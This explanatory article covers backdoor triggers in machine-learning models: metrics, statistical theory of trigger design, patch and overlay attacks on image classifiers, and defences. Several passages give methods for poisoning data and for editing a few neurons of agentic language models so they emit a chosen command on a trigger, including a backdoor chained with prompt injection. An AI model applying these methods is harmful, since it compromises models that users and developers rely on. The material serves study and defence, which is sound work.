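# Backdoor triggers in images, text, tables and sensor data: how they are built and why they work

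## What a backdoor trigger is and how it is measured

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. The model works normally unless its input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, in which case it gives an output that the attacker chose in advance, the target output. A common example is a road-sign classifier that reads signs correctly but reports a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A trigger can also be a word in a sentence, an odd value in a row of loan data, or a short shape in the signal from a sensor.

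A backdoored model passes ordinary testing because developers test it on data held back from training, and those data do not contain the trigger.

### The definition

Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, define a backdoor by comparing two models. In slightly simplified notation:

G(x) = F(x) for every ordinary input x

G(T(x)) = R for every triggered input T(x)

Here x is an input, such as an image or a sentence. F is the clean model, which maps each input to an output such as a label. G is the backdoored model, which has the same types of input and output as F. T is the operation that adds the trigger to an input, so if x is an image of a stop sign, T(x) is that image with the sticker on the sign. R is the target output, which in the basic case is the same for every x.

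Attackers have relaxed most parts of this definition. Li and colleagues describe "partial" backdoors, which respond to the trigger only on inputs from one class. T also doesn't have to be an edit to the input. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) backdoored speech models so that one person's natural voice is the trigger. T is then that person speaking, with nothing added to the recording.

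The two equations also assume a clear boundary between ordinary and triggered inputs. If a yellow sticker ends up on a stop sign by accident, both equations apply and contradict each other. If a yellow leaf lands on the sign, G should equal F, but the network may have learned a looser rule than the attacker intended, one that the leaf also satisfies. Both cases matter when measuring a trigger.

### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

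An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often invisibly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker studies or repeatedly queries a finished model that nobody has tampered with, then computes an alteration that exploits its existing weaknesses, usually a different alteration for each input. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness and can therefore choose the trigger pattern.

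A backdoor trigger is most similar to a universal adversarial patch, a single computed pattern that fools a clean model on many inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls the patch a "ghost" backdoor because it has much the same effect. But the model determines what the patch looks like, and the patch usually succeeds less often than a planted trigger. The paper also distinguishes backdoors from conventional data poisoning, which is noticeable because it lowers accuracy on all inputs.

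In language models, prompt injection is the attack most likely to be confused with a backdoor trigger. The attacker places an instruction in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the weakness to the way applications join untrusted text to a trusted prompt. A backdoor trigger can be text that contains no instruction, such as a date or the name of a project, because the rule for responding to it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). A filter that looks for suspicious instructions therefore finds none.

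A backdoor and a prompt injection can work in sequence. In one of Krčo and colleagues' experiments, a backdoored speech model added an instruction to the target speaker's transcripts. The instruction acted as a prompt injection on a second, untampered language model, which read the transcript and carried out the harmful action in up to 87.5% of cases.

### How triggers get into models

Krčo and colleagues credit the first neural-network backdoor to Geigel (2013). Geigel's proof of concept, unusual by today's standards, used a compromised dataset and modified code to store a malicious payload in a network's weights alongside the data for its intended job. One specific input then made the system interpret the data as that payload.

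Later researchers copied a form of backdoor attack that dates from 2017, when several groups attacked image classifiers. Gu and colleagues built BadNets, the first patch attack. Chen and colleagues used a pair of glasses as a trigger against face recognition. Li and colleagues report that this attack needed only about 50 poisoned examples (training examples altered to link the trigger with the target output) alongside 600,000 images. Liu and colleagues backdoored a finished model without having its original training data. Those classifiers are now outdated, but attackers can still use all of these methods.

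An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning data, controlling the training or editing the weights. Poisoning requires the least from the attacker, who only has to slip altered examples into data that someone else will collect. The victim then trains the backdoor into the model. An attacker who controls the training, such as a hired training service or a publisher of pretrained models, can add any number of poisoned examples and also change the training objective. According to Gao and colleagues, attacks through outsourced training usually have a success rate close to 100%. Malicious code in a training library gives an attacker similar power without seeing the data. Editing the weights bypasses training, and an attacker can do it even after deployment, in the memory of the machine that runs the model.

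Weight editing used to get less attention than poisoning, though researchers had used it on image classifiers by 2020 and language models by 2024. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that editing a handful of neurons is enough to make a language model produce a short command when the trigger is present. They studied models that act as agents, meaning that software executes the commands they write. The team looked for dormant neurons, which are units in the network's last feed-forward layer whose removal barely changes its predictions on normal inputs. They then rewrote the weights of a few of these so that each stays inactive without the trigger but, when the trigger is present, makes the model more likely to output one token (a word or piece of a word) of the target output. An AI coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, had found the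 core idea on its own that February.

The team edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in that layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B. After they fitted the edit on only 23 recorded agent sessions, the model produced the complete target output in 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the sessions without the trigger. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the same approach succeeded in 51% of triggered sessions, or 83.7% when the team fitted the edit on about 2,400 sessions. The abstract overstates these results when it calls the larger models "equally vulnerable".

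The attacker needs write access to the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector that caught 91.4% of edited models without a clean copy for comparison, but it also flagged 9.7% of unedited ones. That false-alarm rate is high for screening a public library of models. If one upload in a thousand carried such an edit, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. Comparing a model with its original weights is much more reliable, but it requires knowing which original to use and having a trustworthy copy of it.

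### Four measures and one invented test

Suppose a classifier sorts images into ten classes, and an attacker has poisoned 250 of its 50,000 training examples. A tester has 1,000 ordinary images, 100 from each class. Unlike most real defenders, the tester also knows the trigger and has a clean version of the same model.

| Measure | What it counts | Result in the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Ordinary inputs that the backdoored model gets right | 940 of 1,000, or 94.0% (clean model: 945, or 94.5%) |
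| Attack success rate | Triggered inputs that give the target output | 873 of 900, or 97% |
| False trigger rate | Look-alikes, without the full trigger, that still give the target output | 4 of 500, or 0.8% |
| Poisoning rate | Training examples that the attacker poisoned | 250 of 50,000, or 0.5% |

Clean accuracy measures how well the first equation holds on typical inputs. The backdoored model's accuracy is half a percentage point lower than the clean model's, but the standard error on a sample of 1,000 is about three quarters of a point, so the difference could easily be chance. A defender without the clean model would not know that accuracy had dropped.

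To check the second equation, the tester measures the attack success rate by stamping the trigger on 900 images. The tester leaves out the 100 whose correct label is already the target output, since getting that output on them wouldn't show that the trigger worked. A 97% success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. If the clean model gives the target output on 9 of the same 900 images, the backdoor accounts for 96 of the 97 points. If the clean model gives it on 500, most of the success comes from the trigger damaging the image. *Rethink Stealthy Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Processing* (Shen, 2022) found that for triggers made of writing style or sentence structure, something other than the backdoor explained most of the reported success. It proposed reporting the difference in success rate between the backdoored and clean models.

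The false trigger rate covers look-alikes such as the yellow leaf. It depends heavily on which look-alikes the tester picks. Many papers instead report an easier measure, such as Zeng and colleagues' "leakage rate", which is how often the target output appears on general inputs with no trigger. Small counts also leave the true rate uncertain. Four hits in 500 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2% and 2%, and no hits in 500 would only show that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

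Krčo and colleagues' results show how much the choice of test inputs can matter. One of their backdoored models, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, responded to 92.4% of the target speaker's clips. It never misfired on a standard collection of other people's speech that the attack had already used in training, but it misfired on 19% of the recordings in another collection.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker poisons, and it has no counterpart in the equations. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) treats it as critical to both the success of an attack and its chance of being noticed, because more poisoned examples strengthen the link between trigger and target output but are easier to detect. The measure does not apply to attacks that edit a model's weights directly.

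### Rarity and reliability

Every trigger must be rare in normal inputs and must work when the attacker uses it. Rarity matters because a trigger that turns up in test data or daily operation will set off the hidden behaviour and make users suspicious, according to the documentation of TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors that began in 2019.

The invented test shows what happens when a trigger meets only one of the demands. Suppose the success rate is still 97%, but the pattern is common and appears in 300 of the 1,000 ordinary images. About 290 of those would give the target output, clean accuracy would drop from 94% to roughly 70%, and the developer would discard the model. Now suppose the pattern never occurs by accident and no look-alike sets off the backdoor, but only 90 of the 900 triggered images give the target output. Nobody would notice this backdoor, but an attacker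 with one chance to use it would have only a 10% chance of success. A clean model also meets the demand for rarity, because it has no hidden behaviour to set off.

Whether a false trigger rate is low enough for the attacker depends on how many look-alike inputs the service receives. At a rate of 0.8%, a service that handles a million inputs a day would make about eight unexplained errors daily if one input in a thousand were a look-alike, and about 400 if one in twenty were.

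How reliable a trigger needs to be also depends on how many chances the attacker gets. An attacker at a face-recognition gate may get a single try, but an agent that runs all day may meet the trigger many times. Krčo and colleagues note that where one harmful action is enough, a lower activation rate can even help the attacker stay hidden. At the 51% that Zeng and colleagues measured on the larger model, three independent encounters would give an 88% chance of at least one success.

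Triggers that are rare in the data can also be easier for people to notice. *BadNL* (2020), an early study of text triggers, calls for a trigger that overlaps little with clean data but avoids low-frequency words, because a human reader would spot them. Combining ordinary words can meet both requirements. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), single-word triggers misfired on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general queries, depending on the model, and two-word combinations on 0.2% to 0.3%. The attack success rate stayed above 94% throughout and rose with the longer combinations.

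## Why a rare pattern can be a reliable switch

A model has to learn the trigger from perhaps a few hundred poisoned examples, respond to it almost every time, and still behave normally on all other inputs. Statistical theory explains how this is possible and which triggers make it easiest.

### What a rare trigger costs in accuracy

In *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on how much accuracy a model loses when it is backdoored. They study models that predict a molecule's properties, such as toxicity, from its graph of atoms and bonds. Their trigger is a small group of atoms attached to the molecule, but the argument works for any kind of input.

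As before, F is the clean model, G the backdoored model and R the target output. Suppose that G follows its hidden rule perfectly:

G(x) = R if x contains the trigger

G(x) = F(x) if it does not

Now take an ordinary input x whose correct label is y. If x does not contain the trigger, G and F give the same answer, so they are right or wrong together. If x contains the trigger by chance and y happens to be R, then G is right. G can make a mistake that F would have avoided only when x contains the trigger and y is something other than R. Averaging over all ordinary inputs gives the bound:

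error of G ≤ error of F + Pr[x contains the trigger and y ≠ R]

In the invented ten-class test, the common pattern appeared in 300 of 1,000 ordinary images. If those images are spread evenly over the classes, 270 of them belong to classes other than the target, so accuracy can fall by up to 27 percentage points. A pattern that occurs in one image in 10,000 can lower accuracy by at most a hundredth of a point, which a test on 1,000 images could not detect. The trigger needs to be rare only outside the target class. For example, if the target output were "speed limit", a mark that appears on many speed-limit signs and on almost no others would lower accuracy very little.

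The bound leaves out inputs that only resemble the trigger, like the yellow leaf on the stop sign. G responds only to the exact trigger, but a trained network learns its own version of the rule and may also respond to look-alikes. To cover them, the probability has to include every ordinary input that sets off the backdoor. If one input in twenty is a look-alike and 0.8% of look-alikes set off the backdoor, they add at most 0.04 percentage points of error, which an accuracy test would miss.

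Poisoning can also disturb predictions on inputs without the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 10%, Nguyen and colleagues' attack lowered clean accuracy from 86.3% to 81.1% on a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they enter the brain. The mislabelled molecules probably shifted the model's decisions on molecules without the trigger, because if G were ideal, a loss that large would mean that at least 5% of ordinary molecules contained the trigger and had the other label. On a toxicity dataset, the loss was only 0.9 points.

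The bound limits only what a trigger costs. Whether the trigger works depends on how easily a model can learn it.

### Where a trigger is easiest to learn

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) analyses which triggers a model can learn while staying accurate on ordinary inputs. In its setup, each input is a list of numbers and belongs to one of two classes. The attacker picks a random share ρ of the training examples (the poisoning rate), adds the same list of numbers to each, and labels them all as the target class. The added list is the trigger. It has a size and a direction, where the direction is which numbers it changes and in what proportion.

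Their first theorem limits the model's error on both kinds of input. If error means the absolute gap between the predicted and the true probability of a class, the theorem simplifies to:

error on ordinary inputs ≤ (e + v) / (1 − ρ)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (e + v) / ρ

Here e is the model's average error on new data with the same mixture of clean and poisoned examples as its training set. The term v is the probability that a clean example lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured in the trigger's direction, for whichever class spreads further. The theorem also requires the trigger to be at least four times as long as the gap between the two class averages in that direction.

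The result depends on the poisoning rate, the trigger's size and direction, and the distribution of the clean data. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the bound multiplies e + v by 200 for triggered inputs and by only 1.005 for ordinary ones. Too little poison can therefore make the trigger unreliable, while too much can reduce clean accuracy. The attacker can reduce v by making the trigger longer or pointing it in the direction where the clean data thin out fastest. If few clean examples lie where the trigger moves an input, the model can give that region its own label without misclassifying many ordinary inputs.

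For Gaussian data, which follow a bell curve in every direction, the clean data thin out fastest in the direction with the lowest variance. Wang and colleagues show that even in that direction, the trigger's length has to grow in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training examples. Going from 10,000 examples to a million makes the required trigger about 22% longer. It has to grow because Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if its errors shrink as fast as a clean model's do, and a clean model keeps improving with more data.

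This minimum disappears if the clean data do not vary at all in some direction. For example, if one corner pixel is black in every clean image, an image in which that pixel is even slightly grey overlaps with no clean example, so v is zero. Wang and colleagues use this result to explain why triggers that people cannot see can work, since real images occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. In a table, the distribution of a column's values matters in the same way.

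In theory, an arbitrarily small trigger can work if the model is flexible and has enough data. With a finite training set, the trigger's size still matters. In one experiment with ResNet, a deep network, trained on handwritten digits, a corner patch with a pixel value of 3 out of 255 gave 91% accuracy on triggered images and 89% on clean ones. At a pixel value of 30, both figures were 99%.

The team also simulated two Gaussian classes in two dimensions, with 100 training examples and a poisoning rate of 20%. They tried triggers of three lengths at five angles and repeated each experiment 20 times. Longer triggers reduced the errors, and triggers at right angles to the line between the class averages worked best. That was also the direction of lowest variance, so the simulation cannot separate the benefit of low variance from that of pointing away from the other class.

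### The best strength for a training trigger

In Wang and colleagues' theory, a larger trigger is always better for the attacker, who uses the same trigger in training and at test time. In practice, the size of the test trigger may be limited, for example to a sticker small enough that nobody will question it. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, therefore keep the test trigger fixed and vary only the strength of the training trigger, α. They find that as α increases, the attack gets stronger up to a point and then weaker.

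The model has two Gaussian classes with the same spread. The attacker takes examples from one class, adds a trigger of strength α and relabels them as the other. The victim trains a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of this score. The attack depends on h, the classifier's weight on the trigger's direction. A test trigger of strength 2 shifts the score by 2h.

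For training with squared error, and a trigger direction unrelated to the difference between the classes, Flynn and colleagues derive this formula:

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

The constants are A = ρq(1 + 2(1 − ρ)m), B = 1 + m and C = ρq(1 + (1 − ρ)m). Here ρ is the poisoning rate, m is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart, and q is larger when the clean data vary less in the trigger's direction. The formula is exact in the limit where the numbers of examples and input dimensions grow together.

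For example, if ρ = 0.05 and m and q are both 1, then A = 0.145, B = 2 and C = 0.0975. The last column of the table also uses the paper's corresponding formula for the weight on the difference between the classes.

| Training strength α | Trigger weight h(α) | Score added in training, α × h(α) | Test strength that flips half the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 6.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 2.9 |
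| 20 | 0.07 | 1.41 | 6.9 |

When α is small, B dominates the denominator and h grows in proportion to α. It peaks at α = √(B/C), or about 4.5, then falls, roughly as 1.5/α once Cα² dominates. An attacker who trains with a trigger of strength 20 gets about the same trigger weight as with a strength of 1, and needs a test trigger more than twice as strong as after training at the peak.

h peaks and then declines because squared error penalises poisoned examples for scoring above +1, the value for the target class, as well as below it. In the example, the original content of a poisoned input contributes about −0.49 once α is very large, so the trigger has to contribute about 1.49. A very strong training trigger can do that with a tiny weight, but with that weight a weaker test trigger has little effect on the score. Logistic loss, a more common choice for classification, doesn't penalise overshooting,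 but h still peaks and then declines because examples that the model already classifies confidently have almost no influence on its weights.

Flynn and colleagues also prove, for squared error, that the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. Weight on a high-variance direction adds noise to the scores of clean examples, so training keeps that weight small. In the illustration, raising q from 1 to 4 doubles the peak weight to 0.33 and halves the best training strength to about 2.3.

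A stronger training trigger also improves clean accuracy. At strength α = 0, the poisoned examples are ordinary examples with wrong labels, and they pull the classifier in the wrong direction. As α grows, they move away from the clean data and interfere less. Increasing α past the point where the attack is most reliable therefore makes the attack less reliable but slightly improves clean accuracy. This improvement disappears when there are far more training examples than input dimensions.

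### How far the theory carries to deep networks

Flynn and colleagues tested their predictions on 12,000 small photographs of airplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, using 80% of them for training. They poisoned 5% of the training images by brightening a two-by-two-pixel patch in the corner of airplane pictures and labelling those pictures as cars. They trained with 20 trigger strengths from 0 to 1.5 but always tested at 0.5, which brightens each patch pixel by about 14% of the full range, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

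The team first trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, on the real photographs and on artificial Gaussian data with the same averages and covariances. The results on both datasets closely followed the theoretical curves. They then trained a deep network, ResNet-18. Clean accuracy again rose with training strength, and the attack success rate peaked and then fell. They separately tested 20 trigger directions, from low to high variance, with both strengths set to 0.5. The attack on ResNet-18 worked best in the low-variance directions.

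The proofs do not cover ResNet-18, because they require a linear score, Gaussian data and a convex loss, meaning one with no false minima where training could get stuck. A deep network also learns its own features from data that already contain the poison. A direction with little variance in the pixels may have much more in the layer used for classification.

Wang and colleagues' theory makes weaker assumptions. The classifier need not be linear, and the inputs can be features a network has already computed. But the theory treats those features as fixed and assumes that the poisoned data are about as easy to learn as the clean data. The evidence from deep networks is also indirect. Wang and colleagues compared four attacks on ResNet-18 and found that the three newer ones changed low-variance dimensions more, relative to the normal spread, than the BadNets patch did. The four attacks differ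 in many other ways, so this does not show that low variance made the newer ones effective.

The theory is therefore a reasonable qualitative guide to small image classifiers, but its formulas cannot give the best trigger strength for a deep network. It is less clear how the theory applies to text, because an attacker cannot shift a sentence slightly in a chosen direction. The results could apply only to the numerical vectors that a language model computes from the words.

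### Spare capacity

In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked when a type of model can contain a backdoor. They define a learning problem's memorization capacity using sets of inputs that do not occur in ordinary data, such as stop signs with a yellow sticker. The capacity is the largest number of separate such sets to which a model of that type could assign any combination of labels while still agreeing with the true classifier on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

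Manoj and Blum prove two theorems about spare capacity. The first is that it is sufficient for a backdoor. If the model can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs in this way, some trigger will succeed with high probability once the attacker adds enough poisoned examples. The number needed depends on the complexity of the type of model and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the number of clean examples, so the poisoning rate can be tiny if the clean dataset is large. Wang and colleagues left open when an attack succeeds as the poisoning rate approaches zero. Manoj and Blum can answer this because they assume that the model fits every training example perfectly, so clean examples cannot override the poisoned ones, however many there are.

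The second theorem is that no attack can succeed, by the paper's definition, when the spare capacity is zero. A successfully backdoored classifier agrees with the true classifier on ordinary inputs but gives triggered inputs the target output instead of their correct label. If both classifiers are available to the learner, it can give triggered inputs either label, so the capacity is at least one.

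Some simple cases show where the capacity comes from:

- **Unused dimensions.** Suppose a linear classifier takes 100 numbers as input, but the data vary in only 60 dimensions. The capacity is then at least 40, enough for 40 different triggers at once. If there are enough spare dimensions, even a random direction will work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the data.
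- **No unused dimensions.** If the data fill a solid region in every dimension, a linear classifier has a capacity of zero. Tilting its boundary to accommodate a trigger would always mislabel some ordinary inputs.
- **A more flexible model.** Now suppose that each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and that every value can occur. A classifier that may switch its answer five times, when the true rule needs only one switch, can still memorise at least two exceptions. Each exception uses one switch to change the answer and another to change it back.

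The second theorem offers limited reassurance because it requires perfect agreement on ordinary inputs. The Gaussian data in Flynn and colleagues' model extend in every direction, so their linear classifier strictly has no spare capacity, but poisoning still gives weight to the trigger. Real attackers can accept a small loss of accuracy, and the rarity bound shows how small that loss can be.

The first theorem has a limit too, since many training methods deliberately avoid fitting every example. Manoj and Blum prove that if a linear classifier has to keep its weights small, enough poisoned examples with short triggers will make a perfect fit impossible. The developer can then tell from the leftover error that something is wrong with the data. By contrast, Manoj and Blum cite experiments in which neural networks fitted random labels, which suggests that deep networks have plenty of spare capacity,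 although the worked examples are all far simpler than a deep network.

### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

A model also uses spare capacity for legitimate purposes, such as learning a road sign that appears only a few times in its training data. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that this makes backdoors impossible to detect in general, because a defender without information about the structure of the training data cannot distinguish them from naturally occurring features.

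If 250 signs in a training set have a yellow sticker and all of them are labelled "speed limit", an attacker may have put them there, or a road authority may use yellow stickers to mark temporary speed limits. Both explanations can produce exactly the same data, so a detector that uses only the data must give the same result in both cases and will be wrong in one of them. A person who recognises the shape of a stop sign under the sticker can do better, but only by using knowledge from outside the dataset.

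The theory of good triggers is of limited use to defenders because legitimate data can fit it too. A pattern that lies far from the clean data, in a direction where those data hardly vary, could be a trigger, but it could also come from a rare disease in a set of medical scans or from the first readings of a new sensor.

Every detector therefore depends on an assumption about how backdoors differ from natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data and build a detector with theoretical guarantees under that assumption. The guarantees do not cover a trigger weaker than some natural feature.

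Many other defences assume that poisoned examples are statistical outliers. Nguyen and colleagues tested one such defence, spectral signatures, which looks for training examples that stand out in a network's internal features. On a dataset of drug side effects, it cut the attack success rate from 98.7% to 39.3% when they chose the trigger without regard to the target class. When they chose a trigger that made the poisoned molecules resemble the target class, the rate fell only from 99.2% to 98.5%. These results support their warning that rarity alone does not make a trigger stealthy, since a rare group of atoms can still make a molecule an outlier.

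Manoj and Blum's approach requires the defender to know every alteration the attacker might make, and that none of them changes an input's correct label. The defender can then use adversarial training, which trains the model to classify even the worst altered version of each example correctly. With enough data, this either produces a model that resists the backdoor or leaves a high training error that exposes the poison. In their trial on handwritten digits, that error rose with the poisoning rate. The approach suits small changes to pixels, which a defender can describe in advance. Listing every object, phrase or voice an attacker might choose is much harder.

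## Small patches and overlays added to images

Most early research on backdoors used image classifiers and triggers that change pixels. The same formula describes patches, which replace a small group of pixels, and overlays, which mix a second picture into the whole image.

### From pixels to triggers

A computer stores an image as a grid of pixels. In a greyscale image, each pixel is one number, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In a colour image, each pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue. A greyscale image of a digit that measures 28 by 28 pixels is therefore stored as 784 numbers.

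The attacker adds the trigger with this formula:

x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original image, t is the trigger pattern and x' is the triggered image. The mask m gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the pattern replaces the original.

Suppose a stop sign is uniformly red, with pixel values (180, 30, 40), and the pattern is yellow (250, 220, 60). The table shows what happens to a pixel under a sticker, a pixel beside it, and a pixel under a faint yellow overlay.

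| Pixel | m | Red value | New pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the patch | 1 | 0 × 180 + 1 × 250 = 250 | (250, 220, 60) |
| Outside the patch | 0 | 1 × 180 + 0 × 250 = 180 | (180, 30, 40) |
| Under a 20% overlay | 0.2 | 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 250 = 194 | (194, 68, 44) |

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and then checks only its accuracy. Their first experiments used handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, which slides pattern detectors called filters across the image. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. The team checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so none of them contained the trigger.

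BadNets added copies of training images with a single-pixel trigger and false labels to the training set, and repeated the attack for all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of triggered images every time, and the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when poisoned copies made up 10% of the training set, a high rate by later standards.

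The team then attacked a traffic-sign detector, using a dataset of 8,612 images. Each trigger was about the size of a sticky note and sat at the bottom of the sign.

| Trigger | Stop signs read as speed limits | Average clean accuracy (clean model: 90.0%) | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs (clean model: 88.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | 90.3% | 89.3% | 82.9% |
| Bomb | 94.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% |
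| Flower | 93.7% | 90.2% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on real speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by 4 to 12 points, even though the averages look harmless. A customer who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

Part of the backdoor also survived when the team retrained a backdoored network's final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of triggered ones. The same trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points in a network retrained from a clean one.

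### Blended overlays

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave every pixel the same mask value, α, which sets the overlay's opacity. At 0 the overlay is invisible, and at 1 it replaces the image. They used two overlays, a Hello Kitty cartoon and a picture of random noise, to attack a face-recognition network whose dataset had about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The attacker knew nothing about the network or its training data and could only add images to that data.

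The attacker can keep the overlay faint in the poisoned images, which someone might inspect, and make it stronger at test time. With 115 poisoned images carrying the cartoon at 2% opacity, the attack succeeded 83% of the time when the test opacity was 20%. Noise is harder to notice than a cartoon, so it could be added at 20% opacity in training. With 115 of these noise-poisoned images, the attack succeeded 54% of the time at a test opacity of 20% and 97% of the time at 50%. Accuracy on clean images stayed within one percentage point of the clean model's 97.8%, and other patterns never triggered the backdoor.

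The poisoning rate was only about 0.02%, but this understates how much poisoned data the attack used relative to the target's own images. The dataset averages about 470 images per person, so 115 poisoned images would be about a fifth of all the images labeled with a typical target's name.

Some of the results fit Flynn and colleagues' later finding that a stronger training trigger can make the attack less effective. With 577 poisoned noise images and a test opacity of 10%, raising the training opacity from 10% to 20% cut the attack success rate from 28% to 7%.

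### Patches that excite chosen neurons

An attacker who has the finished model can compute a pattern tailored to it. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) first fixed the patch's shape and position. They then picked a neuron in a middle layer with strong connections to the layer before it, and adjusted the colours inside the patch to make that neuron respond as strongly as possible. In a face-recognition network, this raised one neuron's value from 0 to 107. Finally, they retrained the later layers so that the neuron's activity led to the target output. Instead of the original training data, they used artificial images that the network confidently assigned to each person.

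The team found that an arbitrary logo affects many neurons slightly. Retraining must then amplify all these small effects, which disturbs the model's normal behaviour. The choice of neuron also matters. The attack success rate was 91.6% and clean accuracy was 71.7% with a well-connected neuron, compared with 47.4% and 57.3% with a randomly chosen neuron that the patch could not excite. The original network's accuracy was about 78%, so even the better attack noticeably reduced accuracy.

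### Why a fixed patch is easy to learn

A fixed patch puts the same pixel values in the same place in each image, and ordinary images contain nothing like it. A single detector for those pixels therefore helps the network fit every poisoned example while barely changing its output on clean ones. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit networks that seemed to respond only to the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, probably because the signs and their triggers appeared at many sizes and angles, but they did have neurons in their last convolutional layer that activated only when the trigger was present.

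A patch detector needs very little of a network's capacity. In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) replaced a path one channel wide through VGG-16, an older image classifier, with a tiny network that detects the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attack success rate was 100% and accuracy on clean images fell by 0.02%. The team trained the detector separately, so this does not show how readily ordinary training would produce one.

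### Size, contrast, position and compression

Larger patches trigger the backdoor more reliably. In Liu and colleagues' face experiments, patches covering 4%, 7% and 10% of the image succeeded 71.5%, 98.8% and 100% of the time. Clean accuracy also rose with patch size, from 55.2% to 78.0%, as Flynn and colleagues' theory predicts for stronger training triggers. But spreading a pattern out can weaken it. A watermark across the whole image succeeded 59.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for a compact logo. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the network's pooling layers, which keep only the strongest response in each region.

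Making the patch more transparent also made it less reliable. For people the network had learned to recognise, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time with a solid patch, 59.2% at 50% transparency and 36.2% at 70%. On other people's faces, the 70% transparent patch succeeded 91% of the time, probably because the network had no confident prediction for the trigger to override.

Shifting a patch slightly can make it much less effective. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. Darkening its grey pixels also reduced the rate sharply, but brightening them made no difference.

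Defenders can exploit this sensitivity with little effort. When the team flipped each image left to right before classifying it, the patch's success rate fell to about 1% and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The defence depends on the attacker having trained with the patch in a single position. Backdoors trained with varied positions and sizes were much harder to disable this way.

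Image compression can weaken a trigger too. JPEG, the most common format for photographs, divides an image into eight-by-eight-pixel blocks and stores fine detail less precisely than broad areas of colour. It should therefore damage a single bright pixel or faint noise more than a solid square several pixels wide. Any loss of contrast matters, since the attack succeeded much less often when Li, Zhai and colleagues darkened their patch.

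In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested 71 transformations and combined six of them, using some to retrain the model and the rest to alter its inputs. The combination greatly reduced the success rates of eight attacks. They argue that simple transformations alone fail against patterns that cover the whole image. Li, Zhai and colleagues, however, found that flipping cut the success rate of their blended trigger to below 1%.

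### Searching for the smallest trigger

Transforming the inputs can disable a trigger, but it does not tell the defender whether the model has a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the trigger. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but not the training data.

To make a clean model read every sign as a speed limit, the defender would usually have to change a large part of each image. In a backdoored model, a change the size of the trigger is enough. For each possible label, Neural Cleanse therefore looks for the mask m and pattern t that minimise:

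classification loss for that label + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The first term is small when nearly all the altered images receive the label. The second penalises large masks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The defender repeats the search for every label, then looks for one whose mask is unusually small.

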